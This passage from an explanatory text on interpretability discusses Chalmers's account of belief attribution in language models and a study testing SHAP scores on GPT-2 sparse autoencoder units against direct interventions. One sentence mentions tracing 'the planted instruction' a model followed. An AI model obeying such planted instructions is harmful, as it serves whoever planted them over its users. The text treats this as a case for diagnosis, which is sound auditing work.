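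Some researchers have started to connect concepts into propositions. One method Chalmers describes uses separate probes to find names and countries in a model's activity, and another probe to determine which name belongs with which country. Together, the probes can identify, for example, that the model represents Greg as living in Italy. But the method works only for the kinds of statement that researchers have prepared for, and it doesn't distinguish belief from other attitudes.

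Chalmers also separates active beliefs from stored ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a network, the activity on one prompt would hold an active belief, and the weights would hold the stored ones. A probe that detects "asthma lowers risk" while the model reads about asthma has detected at most an active belief. The investigator would need to test other prompts before claiming that the model has a stored belief.

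Chalmers argues that researchers can study "generalised" attitudes, which don't require a mind. This is his reply to sceptics, who may object that AI systems have no minds and so can't have attitudes. By this standard, even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal. The definition avoids the dispute about minds, but it also greatly weakens the claim that a model has beliefs. An investigator who uses it shouldn't let readers assume that the model believes things as people do.

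### SHAP applied to the components of a network

SHAP can score the units of a sparse autoencoder instead of words. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* and compared the results with direct intervention. They ran sentences from film reviews through GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and used an autoencoder with 32,768 units for its seventh layer.

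The researchers first trained two probes to tell positive reviews from negative ones. A logistic regression on all the units was right 76% of the time, and a small neural network on 116 of them was right 74% of the time. They then explained the probes' outputs with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler method that multiplies one gradient by the difference from the baseline. They also recorded the probes' weights for comparison.

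To measure each unit's actual effect, they increased its activity in GPT-2 and recorded how this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word. The table shows rank correlations between the scores and these effects for the 116 units. "Size" ignores whether a unit pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful", while "direction" includes it. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

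| Probe | Score | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | SHAP and both gradient methods | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Logistic regression | Probe weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Neural network | Single gradient | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Neural network | Probe weights | −0.01 | not applicable |

Xie and Al-Moubayed count four of eight tests for the logistic regression as surviving, and two of seven for the neural network. But SHAP and the gradient methods are mathematically identical for a logistic regression, so the four successes amount to two distinct results. In a further check with random sets of 20 units, no result survived correction across all the draws.

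For the neural network, the rankings from SHAP and the gradient methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but none correlated with the measured effects above 0.28. Agreement between attribution methods was therefore not evidence that they had found the units that mattered in GPT-2. The earlier warning about agreement between SHAP and LIME also applies inside a network.

The experiment was a harder test of SHAP than necessary. SHAP explained the probes, while the interventions measured GPT-2, and a correct explanation of a probe can be a poor explanation of the underlying model. The direction scores also averaged signed SHAP values over 2,000 sentences. For the logistic regression, this average equals a unit's weight times the difference between its mean activity in those sentences and its mean activity in the baseline sentences. Both sets were random samples from the same collection,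 so the sign of that difference was mostly chance.

SHAP values for individual sentences matched the direction of the measured effects better than the averaged values did, but the correlations were still weak. Among units active in a sentence, their average correlations with the measured effects were 0.14 and 0.09 for the two probes, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged values.

The researchers also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a clause that expressed an opinion, SHAP identified the units whose activity had changed with an AUC of 0.79. When they deleted the only opinion word, the AUC was 0.52, close to guessing, even though GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases. The researchers suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many units. The effect of something missing is hard to show with attribution, whether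 to units or to input features.

These results show that an investigator who scores a model's internal units still has to change those units and watch the model's output. The results come from one small model, one layer and one task, so SHAP could perform differently on a current frontier model.

### When input attributions are enough

Input attributions are enough to show which part of a prompt led to an answer, if the investigator confirms the result by removing that part and generating a new answer. This covers many practical cases, such as finding the passage a model misread or the planted instruction it followed. The investigator should also run the question without the passage to learn whether the model needed it at all.

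Testing the claim that the model treats asthma as lowering risk requires many prompts that vary the patient and the wording. Questions about what follows from the claim also help, such as which of two patients should go home first. If the answers are consistent, a dispositionalist may be satisfied without looking inside the model.

It makes sense to look inside the network when the claim is explicitly about a belief representation, or when different internal states would produce the same answers. For example, a model that believes something would give the same answers as one playing a character who believes it. To look inside, an investigator needs access to the model's internal activity, a probe that passes the accuracy, coherence and uniformity tests, and an intervention that changes answers to related questions. An outside auditor who can only send prompts and read replies can't do this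 and should report how the model behaves without claiming that it represents the proposition as true.
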